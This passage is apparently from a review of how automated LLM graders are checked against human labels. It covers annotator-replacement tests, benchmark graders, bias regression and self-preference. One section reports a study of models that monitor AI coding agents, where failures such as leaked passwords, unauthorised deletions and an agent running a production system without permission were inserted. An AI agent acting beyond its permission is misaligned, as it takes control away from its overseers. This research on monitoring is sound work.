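These figures are far below 0.89, and they fall further when the top systems count for more. On DRAGUN, counting words gave a higher ordinary tau than either model. Judging a whole report is harder than judging a passage, and newer models might do better. A different judge, which had the rubrics that DRAGUN's human assessors wrote, reached 0.87. That fits Soboroff's exception for graders with extra human information, though this judge also differed in other ways.

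Circularity affected the pilot as well. Llama 3.1 beat Qwen 2.5 only on RAGTIME, where the official scores came from Auto-ARGUE, which was built on a Llama model. Farzi and colleagues say this is unsurprising. The difference is small but in the direction expected from circularity.

RAG4Reports, a 2026 workshop contest, used RAGTIME reports that people had judged. *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, describes the winning entry, which checked whether the first source cited for each sentence supported it, but not whether the report answered the request. It reached a tau of 0.56 against the human ranking, compared with 0.64 for the organisers' own Auto-ARGUE and 0.22 for ranking reports by length alone. Another of the team's judges, which scored reports against a five-point checklist, had reached 0.67 for nugget coverage in the pilot but reached only 0.30 in the contest, probably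 because the human ranking gave a lot of weight to citations.

The first full round took entries until 14 October 2026, and TREC Auto-Judge scheduled the comparison with human labels for after that year's TREC conference. The proposal is to name the judge with the highest average score "BEST Auto-Judge" and encourage researchers to use it whenever they cannot get human labels. It sets no minimum score, so a judge could win the title and still rank many of the top systems in the wrong order. Tests with runs designed to fool the judges would come only in the second year.

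## Two statistical tests for replacing a human annotator

TREC Auto-Judge sets no minimum score. Researchers who need one usually use the level of agreement between human annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and six annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. It concludes from the small gap that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

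They may be right, but the sample was small. Raw agreement was 86.7% over 180 judge–human comparisons and 88.9% over 90 human–human comparisons. Even if every comparison were independent, the uncertainty in that 2.2-point gap would be about plus or minus eight points, so the judge could be ten points worse than a person or six points better. To rule out an unacceptable loss, the developers would have needed a non-inferiority test, with the largest acceptable loss set beforehand and enough labels to show that the true loss was smaller.

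Medical researchers use such tests to compare a new drug with an established one. They usually run these trials when they cannot run one designed to show that the new drug is better than a placebo or another treatment. The FDA, the US drug regulator, covers them in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, not just the best estimate, lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

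Choosing the margin is the hard part. In its guidance, the European Medicines Agency requires researchers to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no rule can cover every clinical situation. The agency has drafted a replacement for that guidance, the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

### The Alternative Annotator Test

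*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three human annotators who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It doesn't need gold labels, because it scores the model and each annotator by how well they match the other annotators.

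The researcher first sets one annotator aside. For each item, the researcher compares that person's label with the labels of the remaining annotators, then does the same with the model's label. If the labels are categories, the score is a share:

S = (remaining annotators who chose the same label) / (all remaining annotators)

For numerical ratings, the score is the negative of the root-mean-square distance from the remaining annotators' ratings, so a higher score again means a closer match. Ties are common. For example, if two annotators remain and they disagree, the model may agree with one and the absent annotator with the other, so both score 1/2.

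The researcher then calculates two shares over all the items:

ρ_f = share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the annotator

ρ_h = share of items on which the annotator scores at least as high as the model

Ties count towards both shares, so they cancel in the difference ρ_h − ρ_f. What remains is the share of items on which the annotator was strictly closer to the group, minus the share on which the model was. A t-test then checks whether this difference is below a margin ε:

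t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is ρ_h − ρ_f and n is the number of items. Each item scores 1 if the annotator was closer, −1 if the model was, and 0 for a tie, and s is the standard deviation of these scores. A strongly negative t is evidence that the model is better than the annotator or worse by less than the margin.

The researcher repeats this with each annotator set aside in turn. Several tests give the model several chances to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a correction that remains valid when the tests share data. With m annotators, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with this cutoff:

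cutoff(i) = (i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

The model wins against the annotator with the largest p-value that meets its cutoff, and against every annotator with a smaller p-value. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which means two out of three. A win only shows that the model is not worse than that annotator by more than the margin, so a model can pass while being slightly worse than every annotator it replaces.

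Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. They reason that experts are expensive and hard to find, so replacing them saves more and can justify a larger loss.

### A worked example

Suppose three trained students have each labelled 100 items. The model is at least as close to the group as annotator 1 on 84 items, and annotator 1 is at least as close as the model on 90. They therefore tied on 74 items, annotator 1 was strictly closer on 16, and the model was strictly closer on 10. The difference d̄ is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, and s is about 0.509. With the margin of 0.15 for skilled annotators,

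t = (0.06 − 0.15) / (0.509 / √100) ≈ −1.77

and p is about 0.04. On its own, this passes the usual 0.05 threshold. But with three annotators, the Benjamini-Yekutieli cutoffs are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, so even the loosest one rules it out. A model with exactly this result against all three students would win against none of them.

With the same labels, the result also depends on how the researcher classifies the three students. If they count as experts, the margin is 0.2, t is −2.75 and p is about 0.004, which meets even the strictest cutoff. If they count as crowd workers, the margin is 0.1 and p is about 0.22. Sample size can change the result too. With 200 items and the same proportions, p at the 0.15 margin falls to about 0.006, so a failed test may mean only that the sample was too small.

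Calderon and colleagues tried a range of margins with four models. Above 0.3, the models passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 they failed on nearly every one. Between those values, the result depends heavily on the margin chosen. They accept any margin that a researcher can reasonably justify, and they list the consequences of annotation mistakes as one consideration. But their rule of thumb ignores those consequences and sets the most lenient margin where the human annotators are most expert, which is often where a wrong label does the most harm.

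### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, and small open models from Meta and Mistral. The open models could not read images, so the two image tasks used only the other four. The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples.

| Task | Annotators | Margin | Models that passed |
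|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings from restaurant reviews (CEBaB-S) | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about parts of a restaurant visit (CEBaB-A) | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| How two words are related (WAX) | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes (KiloGram) | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| How climate news frames its story (Framing) | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
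| Quality of prompts (10K Prompts) | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions (Lesion) | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers (LGBTeen) | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 25 of 56 cases. Putting four labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, and two then passed on SummEval. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered performance in 45% of cases.

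MT-Bench, where GPT-4 earned its reputation as a grader, was the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompt. GPT-4o would have done well by the informal standard of 2023, since it matched the majority vote on 68% of items, while pairs of people agreed on 66%. But each annotator had labelled only 82 items on average, and most items had just two annotators. Setting one aside usually left a single person to compare with, which makes the test noisy. We can't conclude from the failure that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because these labels were insufficient to show that it was close enough.

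A model can also pass overall but fail on part of the task. On skin lesions, all four models passed when judging colours but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On the support dataset, five of six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on whether the reply suited the writer's mental state. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each aspect separately.

Testing each aspect doesn't help if nearly every item deserves the same label. In SummEval, experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 out of 5 for factual consistency. Mistral's model gave 97% of them a 5 and beat all three experts, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. A model that always answered 5 would also pass, because it could lose to an annotator on at most about 11% of items, and the margin for experts is 20%. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels,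 so that each label counts equally.

Researchers have started using the test to justify their judges. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of questions that may rest on false assumptions, compared its judge with three graduate students on 74 questions with true assumptions and 72 with false ones. The judge beat the students in every case. This result is better evidence than two similar kappas, but it shows only that the judge can stand in for graduate students in language technology.

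### AltRA-Test: when no one labels every item

In many projects, hundreds of people each label a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated only ten pairs of texts, far too few to test the model against any one person. The paper therefore calls the winning rate uninformative and reports the average of ρ_f over all annotators, which is useful for comparing models but has no pass mark.

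*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test designed for this situation. All three developers of the earlier test worked on it. The new test doesn't use annotators' identities. It requires only that each item have at least three human labels, and it measures how agreement changes when a label from the model replaces one of them.

The test is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. In each round, a program does the following:

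1. It draws items at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample.
2. For each item, it draws three human labels at random to form a human panel.
3. It copies that panel and replaces one randomly chosen label with the model's, which gives a mixed panel.
4. It calculates agreement across all the human panels, R_h, and across all the mixed panels, R_m, using Krippendorff's alpha.

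It then adds a margin to the change in agreement:

adjusted gap = (R_m − R_h) + c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here k is the number of labels in a panel and k_c is the panel size for which the researcher chose c. Both are normally 3, so the fraction is 1. For larger panels, the fraction shrinks the margin, because one label in ten affects agreement less than one label in three. The model passes if the fifth percentile of the adjusted gap over all rounds is above zero.

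1 − R_h is the disagreement among people, so the margin is wider on tasks where people disagree more. By default, c is 0.1, which lets disagreement grow by a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the agreement of the mixed panels may fall to 0.56. Their agreement may fall to 0.89 if human agreement is 0.90, and to 0.12 if it is 0.20.

The drop in agreement is somewhat larger for the model itself than for the whole panel. Three labels form three pairs, and the model's label is in two of them. If the model uses each category about as often as people do, a drop from 0.60 to 0.56 for the whole panel means the model agrees with people at about 0.54.

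The fifth-percentile rule also requires a model to exceed the floor by some margin. On SummEval, where human agreement was 0.60, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 0.58 at best in the mixed panels. That is above the floor of 0.56, but the model failed because the estimate was too uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.65 and passed.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answer to every item and could make the model more or less error-prone than the people. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were better than the people passed the test, as did about 1% of those that were worse. With 100 items, 88% of the better models passed. On tasks with only two possible labels, 82% of the better models passed, even with 200 items. The results were about the same whether each simulated person labelled one item or all 200.

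The new test also did better in these simulations than the Alternative Annotator Test and a third test, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). In the third test, which is based on the Turing test, a model passes if it can replace a person on a panel without noticeably raising or lowering the panel's agreement. A model that makes the labels more consistent can therefore fail. This rule suits a study of how people differ, but not one that needs a single good label for each item.

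### 18 models on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. Eleven of the datasets did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Not every model could handle every medium, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering, models passed in 71 pairs, or 35%. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, they passed in 95, or 47%.

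The lower figure is the safer one. The proof that AltRA-Test rarely approves a bad model assumes that the researcher chose the model and prompt without looking at the test items. Trying five prompts on the same items and keeping the best gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. A researcher who wants to try several prompts should choose one on some of the items and run the test on the rest.

The dataset mattered more than the model. All 11 text models passed on restaurant star ratings. None passed on the persuasiveness of arguments, the severity of hate speech, the quality of image captions or the intensity of loneliness in a text. On loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but agreement in the mixed panels was at most 0.69 with any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, passed on 8 of 17, about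 as many as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 models.

In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model than without it. Omar and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model was a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. But a model can also raise agreement by always giving the most typical answer, which would hide real differences of opinion.

A pass means little when the human annotators barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05, because the human labels were then close to random too. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their own 20 datasets fall below that, including SOMOS, a set of ratings of synthetic speech with a human agreement of 0.05.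 All seven audio models passed on SOMOS in a comparison with the earlier test.

That comparison covered the 94 pairs where both tests could run. AltRA-Test approved 44 models and the Alternative Annotator Test, with a margin of 0.1, approved 42. The tests agreed on 68 pairs, for a kappa of about 0.44. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test approved nine models and the older test approved none. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test approved four and the older test approved nine. Without gold labels, nobody can tell which verdicts were right, so a researcher who reports a pass should say which test and margin produced it.

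### Human agreement as the standard

Both tests use the annotators' shared judgement as the standard. Omar and colleagues defend this by arguing that many tasks have no other standard. We can test code by running it, but the quality of a summary depends on what people think of it. If people who label independently agree well above chance, they are probably responding to something real in the items, and a replacement should respond to it too.

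Omar and colleagues could check the test directly on one of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, which contains small photographs with an official label and labels from many people for each. The average person matched the official label 94% of the time. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt they tried, nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on tasks that people find easy, but weaker evidence that it works on tasks where people are often wrong.

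Neither test can show that a model is right where the annotators share a mistake. Suppose crowd workers all label the same 90 of 100 items correctly and make the same mistakes on the other ten. A model that gives the same labels as they do ties with every annotator on every item and easily passes the Alternative Annotator Test. But a model that labels all 100 items correctly loses to every annotator on ten of them, and it fails because its d̄ is 0.10, exactly the margin for crowd workers.

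Calderon and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Under their test, the best possible judge always gives the annotators' majority label on tasks with categories and their average on tasks with ratings. Detecting something most annotators miss can therefore only lower a model's score. Soboroff's objection to model-written answer keys applies here with the roles reversed, since people now set the upper limit on measured performance.

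Omar and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which people who made a mistake on an item tended to choose the same wrong label. AltRA-Test still approved 2% of the worse models, compared with 18% for the Alternative Annotator Test. But whether one simulated person made a mistake on an item did not depend on whether the others did, so the simulation did not include items that nearly everyone gets wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with the annotators.

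A researcher with some gold labels can avoid much of this problem. In one version of Calderon and colleagues' test, the researcher compares the model and each person with the correct answers and sets the margin to zero. In another, the researcher checks whether the model matches a single trusted expert better than cheaper annotators do. In either version, a researcher could make a model look good by choosing careless annotators for it to beat, and Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure cannot fully prevent this. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and to publish the labels.

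Some items have more than one reasonable label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge can then look better on one measure of agreement with humans and worse on another. Many earlier studies discarded the disagreement among raters by reducing the human ratings of each item to a single label before comparing them with the judge.

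Pooling annotators can also obscure the views of a group that differs from the rest. The 123 annotators of DICES-350 belong to 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed AltRA-Test on the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them failed in two more groups. The failures were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests will sometimes fail one by chance. Still, a developer who wants a safety judge to reflect each group would need to test the judge against each group separately, with at least three annotators from that group for every item.

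People's labels also depend on what the researcher asks them to judge. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long pieces of generated text. The qualities these annotators rated varied widely between studies, although they were somewhat consistent within each type of task. A model that passes against one study's annotators may therefore fail against another's, even if the researchers in both studies say they measured quality.

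Judges that agree closely with people overall can still make a specific and predictable kind of error. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, judges agreed with people about whether an answer was correct at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the agreement between people. Yet each judge rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. When a judge rejects a valid but unexpected answer, the model loses points that a person would have given it.

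Neither test can show that a model is fit to grade items unlike those in the sample, because both treat the sample as a random draw from the items the model will later grade. Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each subject area, with one correction across all of them, but they concede that collecting three people's labels in each of hundreds of areas may be impractical. Using the grader can also change the items, as in the TREC simulation. A grader that passed the test on last year's answers would need a new test, with new human labels, once developers began building its scores into their systems.

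## How graders were checked for published AI evaluations

OpenAI let models grade two of its new benchmarks in 2025. PaperBench has AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, and HealthBench tests medical conversations. OpenAI kept people as the main graders for a third, GDPval, which tests professional work in 44 occupations.

| Benchmark | Grader | Human labels used to check it | Grader's match with people | People's match with each other | Replaced people? |
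|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | o3-mini | Pass/fail marks on attempts at five papers | F1 of 0.83 | Not reported | Yes |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Doctors' verdicts on 34 standard criteria | About the same as between doctors | Macro F1 of 0.67 | Yes |
| GDPval | A model trained for the job | Experts' choices between pieces of work | 66% | 71% | No |

F1 combines precision, the share of the grader's passes that deserved to pass, with recall, the share of deserving items that it passed:

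F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HealthBench uses macro F1, which averages the F1 score for passes and the F1 score for fails, so a grader cannot score well by passing everything.

### PaperBench

For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) picked 20 papers from a 2024 conference and wrote a rubric for each with one of its authors. The rubrics break the work of replicating the papers into 8,316 items that a grader can pass or fail, such as whether the code implements a particular method. The score is a weighted average of the items. Marking one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so the researchers built a judge that takes one item at a time, reads the paper and the most relevant files, and decides whether the item passes.

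PaperBench tested several OpenAI models as judges by comparing their marks with human marks on partial replications of five papers. Random marking had an F1 of 0.49. GPT-4o reached 0.73 at $120 per paper, o3-mini reached 0.83 at $66, and o1 reached 0.84 at $830. PaperBench chose o3-mini. It estimated that an expert would cost $1,200 per paper. At those rates, grading all 646 of its runs would cost about $775,000 by hand and $43,000 with o3-mini.

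Starace and colleagues concede that the judge is less accurate than an expert, but they treat experts as perfect in their chart of cost against accuracy. Without a second set of expert marks, we can't tell how much of the gap between the judge's 0.83 and a perfect 1 comes from the judge's errors and how much from ordinary disagreement between people.

The judge's accuracy also varied by type of item, and it was lowest on the items that contributed most to the differences between agents' scores. Its F1 was 0.94 on whether results matched the paper, 0.82 on whether the code had run properly, and 0.72 on whether the agent had written the right code. Nearly all the agents' points came from writing code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on those items, 1.8% on running the code and 0.7% on matching results.

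A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code-writing items. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), a study of ways to help agents replicate research, used part of it and kept o3-mini as the judge.

The judge must have done better on the weakest attempts than you would expect from its score of 0.72. When o3-mini was the agent, it scored only 5.1% on code-writing items, so the judge can't have wrongly passed much more than 5% of those items. An attempt that contains almost no code is easy for a judge to mark as a fail. Better attempts are harder to mark, and there will be more of them as agents improve.

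### HealthBench

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. Doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets them, which is a much narrower job than judging medical advice unaided. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as doctors' grades matched each other.

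Matching how well doctors agree with each other is not a high bar for HealthBench's grader. OpenAI published the doctors' labels, which cover 29,511 judgements with two to five doctors on each. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical models with openly documented training data, reports that a doctor compared with the others on the same item has a macro F1 of 0.672. The labels cover only HealthBench's 34 standard criteria, for behaviour such as referring emergencies. This check therefore doesn't test the grader on criteria that apply to a single conversation, which make up most of the benchmark's criteria.

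By 2026 some users had replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader. The MeditronFO developers use Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, which scored 0.698 on the same labels, slightly above the doctors. A clinician who reviewed 60 items from an early version of the project's training data found factual errors in six and unsafe recommendations in four. Gemma flagged three of the six and two of the four. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume from the HealthBench result that Gemma grades well on other medical tasks.

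The version of HealthBench in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation software, uses GPT-4o mini as the judge by default. GPT-4o mini was the weakest of the five models tested as PaperBench judges, with an F1 of 0.59, though that was a very different task. The software includes the comparison with doctors' labels as a separate test, so users can check a judge before relying on it.

### GDPval

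For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals write tasks based on their own work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from a model and a person, spending over an hour on each comparison. The researchers also trained an automated grader for the 220 tasks they released publicly. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

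Many researchers would accept a five-point loss. Calderon and colleagues allow a 20-point margin when a model replaces experts, although their test measures agreement differently. OpenAI still recommends human graders and offers the automated grader as an experimental service that doesn't cover every public task.

This caution makes sense for GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. A grader biased towards models by only three percentage points would have raised that above 50%, and OpenAI would have reported that a model had caught up with professionals. An agreement rate of 66% doesn't show whether the grader has such a bias.

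OpenAI used GPT-5 as a judge elsewhere in the study, in an experiment on improving GPT-5's own work. GPT-5 helped choose the best of four attempts, and people then judged the results. A bad choice would lower the quality of the work, but people would still be measuring that quality.

### Separating harshness from favouritism

To find out whether a grader leans towards a particular model, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, use regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain each score as a sum of separate effects. With a term for length included, the sum looks like this:

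score = baseline + grader + model + (grader × model) + (grader × length)

The grader term measures how harsh or lenient a grader is in general. The model term measures how good the model's answers are. The grader × model term measures any extra credit that one grader gives one model, and the last term measures how much a grader rewards longer answers.

Suppose a person and an automated grader both score answers from two models out of 10, with these averages:

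| | Model A | Model B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Automated grader | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The automated grader scores one point lower than the person overall, which doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know which model is better. But it puts A two points ahead of B, while the person puts A one point ahead, so the grader seems biased towards A.

The automated grader might instead be favouring long answers. Suppose A's answers are 200 words longer on average, and for every 100 extra words the grader's score rises half a point more than the person's, even among answers from the same model. Length then accounts for 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, which is all of A's extra lead. The developer should deal with the effect of length, and has no evidence that the grader favours A.

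A step from 5 to 6 may be a bigger improvement than a step from 9 to 10, so Dubois and colleagues estimate a continuous scale underlying the scores, along with the points that divide it into whole numbers. They also use Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. When they tried the method on simulated data with a favouritism effect, the ranges partly overlapped, and they concluded that a firm answer would need more data.

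The regression can also explain a poor agreement score. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha among the graders was below zero, which would normally mean their scores are useless. After the researchers removed each grader's average harshness, alpha rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better but had used different parts of the scale.

Dubois and colleagues suggest accepting a grader as close enough to a person only if the whole plausible range for its effect on scores falls within limits the developer has set as too small to matter. A common choice is 0.18 either side of zero on the regression's scale, and a shift of that size would raise an answer's chance of reaching a given score from 50% to about 54%. Unlike the non-inferiority tests for replacing annotators, this test also rejects a grader for being consistently too generous or too harsh.

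All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show that the method can find biases the researchers added, but not how large such biases are in practice. The regression also needs some overlap between the models' answers. If every answer from A is longer than every answer from B, the regression can't easily separate the grader's preference for A from a preference for length. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary of the work, presents the regression as a way to compare models and check the grader in a single analysis.

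### RAND's comparison with experts and non-experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, tested graders on four kinds of work that experts had already scored. These were school essays, answers to specialised biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and models' responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, giving the model the original rubric in a single prompt, worked best overall. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 13.4% of the scale on essays, 12.0% on biology, 9.8% on harmful requests and 3.8% on DNA orders.

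RAND's headline figure of 9 to 25 percentage points is GPT-4.1's improvement over weaker automated graders. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was about 25 points lower than the 34.6% error of Prometheus, an open model trained specifically for grading. On DNA orders, it was 9 points lower than the 12.9% error of the small GPT-4.1 nano.

RAND also recruited three administrative assistants to mark essays and three research assistants with little biology training to mark the biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which was not. With so few graders, the results depend heavily on who they are. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage on biology was 5.3 points and was significant.

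GPT-4.1 used less than a thousandth of the time and money that the non-experts did. That is a good reason to use it in place of non-experts, as RAND recommends. It is a weaker reason to replace the experts whose scores served as the gold labels, and RAND urges benchmark developers to check a grader against such experts before using it.

### Apollo's comparison of calibration and cost

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (Apollo Research, July 2026) compared 16 models as monitors of AI coding agents. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions. The models then scored 2,904 sessions for severity from 1 to 10.

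Apollo measured how well each monitor ranked sessions and how accurately it scored them, because monitors have different uses. A team that wants to read the 50 worst sessions needs a good ranking, which Apollo measured by rank correlation with its reference scores. A team that reviews every session scoring above 8 needs accurate scores, so Apollo also measured the average error in points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, at 0.90 points.

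Cost varied much more than quality among the better models. Opus 4.8 cost $0.42 per session. Claude Sonnet 5, without extended reasoning, reached a correlation of 0.89 for $0.19. Averaging Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92 but cost $0.89, more than four times as much as Sonnet 5. Apollo chose and tested that trio on the same data, so the real gain is probably smaller.

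Running the same model several times helped less than averaging scores from different models. Repeated runs cancel random variation in a model's scores but not its bias.

The reference scores also came from models. Apollo Research used a longer process in which several models, told what failure had been inserted, scored each session and reviewed the result. It adjusted the process until the scores matched its staff's judgement in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. The comparison is therefore best read as a test of which cheap grader comes closest to an expensive, spot-checked one. Apollo warns that a cheap grader could do well by sharing the expensive grader's errors.

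### When the grader changes

The users who replaced GPT-4.1 on HealthBench got different scores. *MeditronFO* gives three sets for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at its lowest reasoning setting:

| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard conversations | Standard criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

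Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, but their scores differ by more than nine points on the full benchmark. The GPT-4.1 scores are for answers OpenAI generated itself. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for single conversations and stricter on the standard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount can't make their scores comparable. Qwen, from Alibaba, is the most worrying case because its score almost matches GPT-4.1's on the standard criteria, the only ones with doctors' labels, but is more than twice as high on the hard conversations. The MeditronFO developers therefore compare models only when the same grader has scored them.

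Upgrading a grader to a newer version of the same model can also change its scores. In one of Apollo's sessions, an agent assigned to fix a bug ran a full production system without permission. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it 2 and Sonnet 5 scored it 5, so the upgrade helped. In another session, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, and the reference severity was 2. GPT-5.4 scored it 5 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7. A company that sent every score of 7 or more to a person for review would start getting false alarms like this one after the upgrade, even though GPT-5.5 is one of the best monitors in the study.

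Rewording a grader's prompt can increase its error more than changing the model. Dev and colleagues at RAND had a model rewrite the rubric for harmful requests to make it clearer and more detailed. GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. Three of the other four models ended up with almost exactly the same error, which suggests that the new rubric had broken the scoring altogether. The researchers noticed because they had expert scores to compare with. A developer who made the same change without rechecking the grader would have missed the problem.

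A model can change without the developer's knowledge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a company hosting a model may change its configuration in ways that are hard to detect from overall results. It advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and the prompts, to keep the grader's full logs, and to use the same grader and rubric for every model they compare. It also advises them to document any changes to the protocol and how those changes affected the results.

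This is advice, and the network doesn't explicitly tell evaluators to repeat the comparison with human labels after each update. The network also points to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An unrecorded change of grader would make an evaluation hard to reproduce, but the requirement is about evaluations in general, and evaluators have to work out how it applies to graders.

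Repeating the check needn't cost much if the human labels still exist. Starace and colleagues released their hand-marked replications so that others could test new judges. Marking all five again would cost about $330 at o3-mini's prices. They expect PaperBench scores to become more reliable as judges improve, but scores from different judges won't be directly comparable unless someone regrades the old attempts. The hand-marked replications date from 2025, so testing a new judge on them won't reveal how well it handles the more complete attempts that newer agents produce.

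## Models that grade their own answers

Developers often use one model both to write answers and to grade them, as many companies do with AI-written code. This is cheap and convenient, but it only works if the model grades its own answers as strictly as it grades others. Early experiments suggested that models favour their own answers. Later experiments found that much of this apparent favouritism had other causes, though some of it remains.

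### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries written by people. Each model saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. In one test it had to choose the better summary, and in the other it had to choose the one it had written. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to offset position bias. Swapping the order made GPT-4 reverse its preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

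GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. The study had no human ratings of quality, but comparing the models' ratings gave some evidence of bias. If GPT-4 rates its own summary as better than GPT-3.5's with 60% confidence, GPT-3.5 should rate its own as better with 40% confidence. For each pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in the pair overrated its own summaries.

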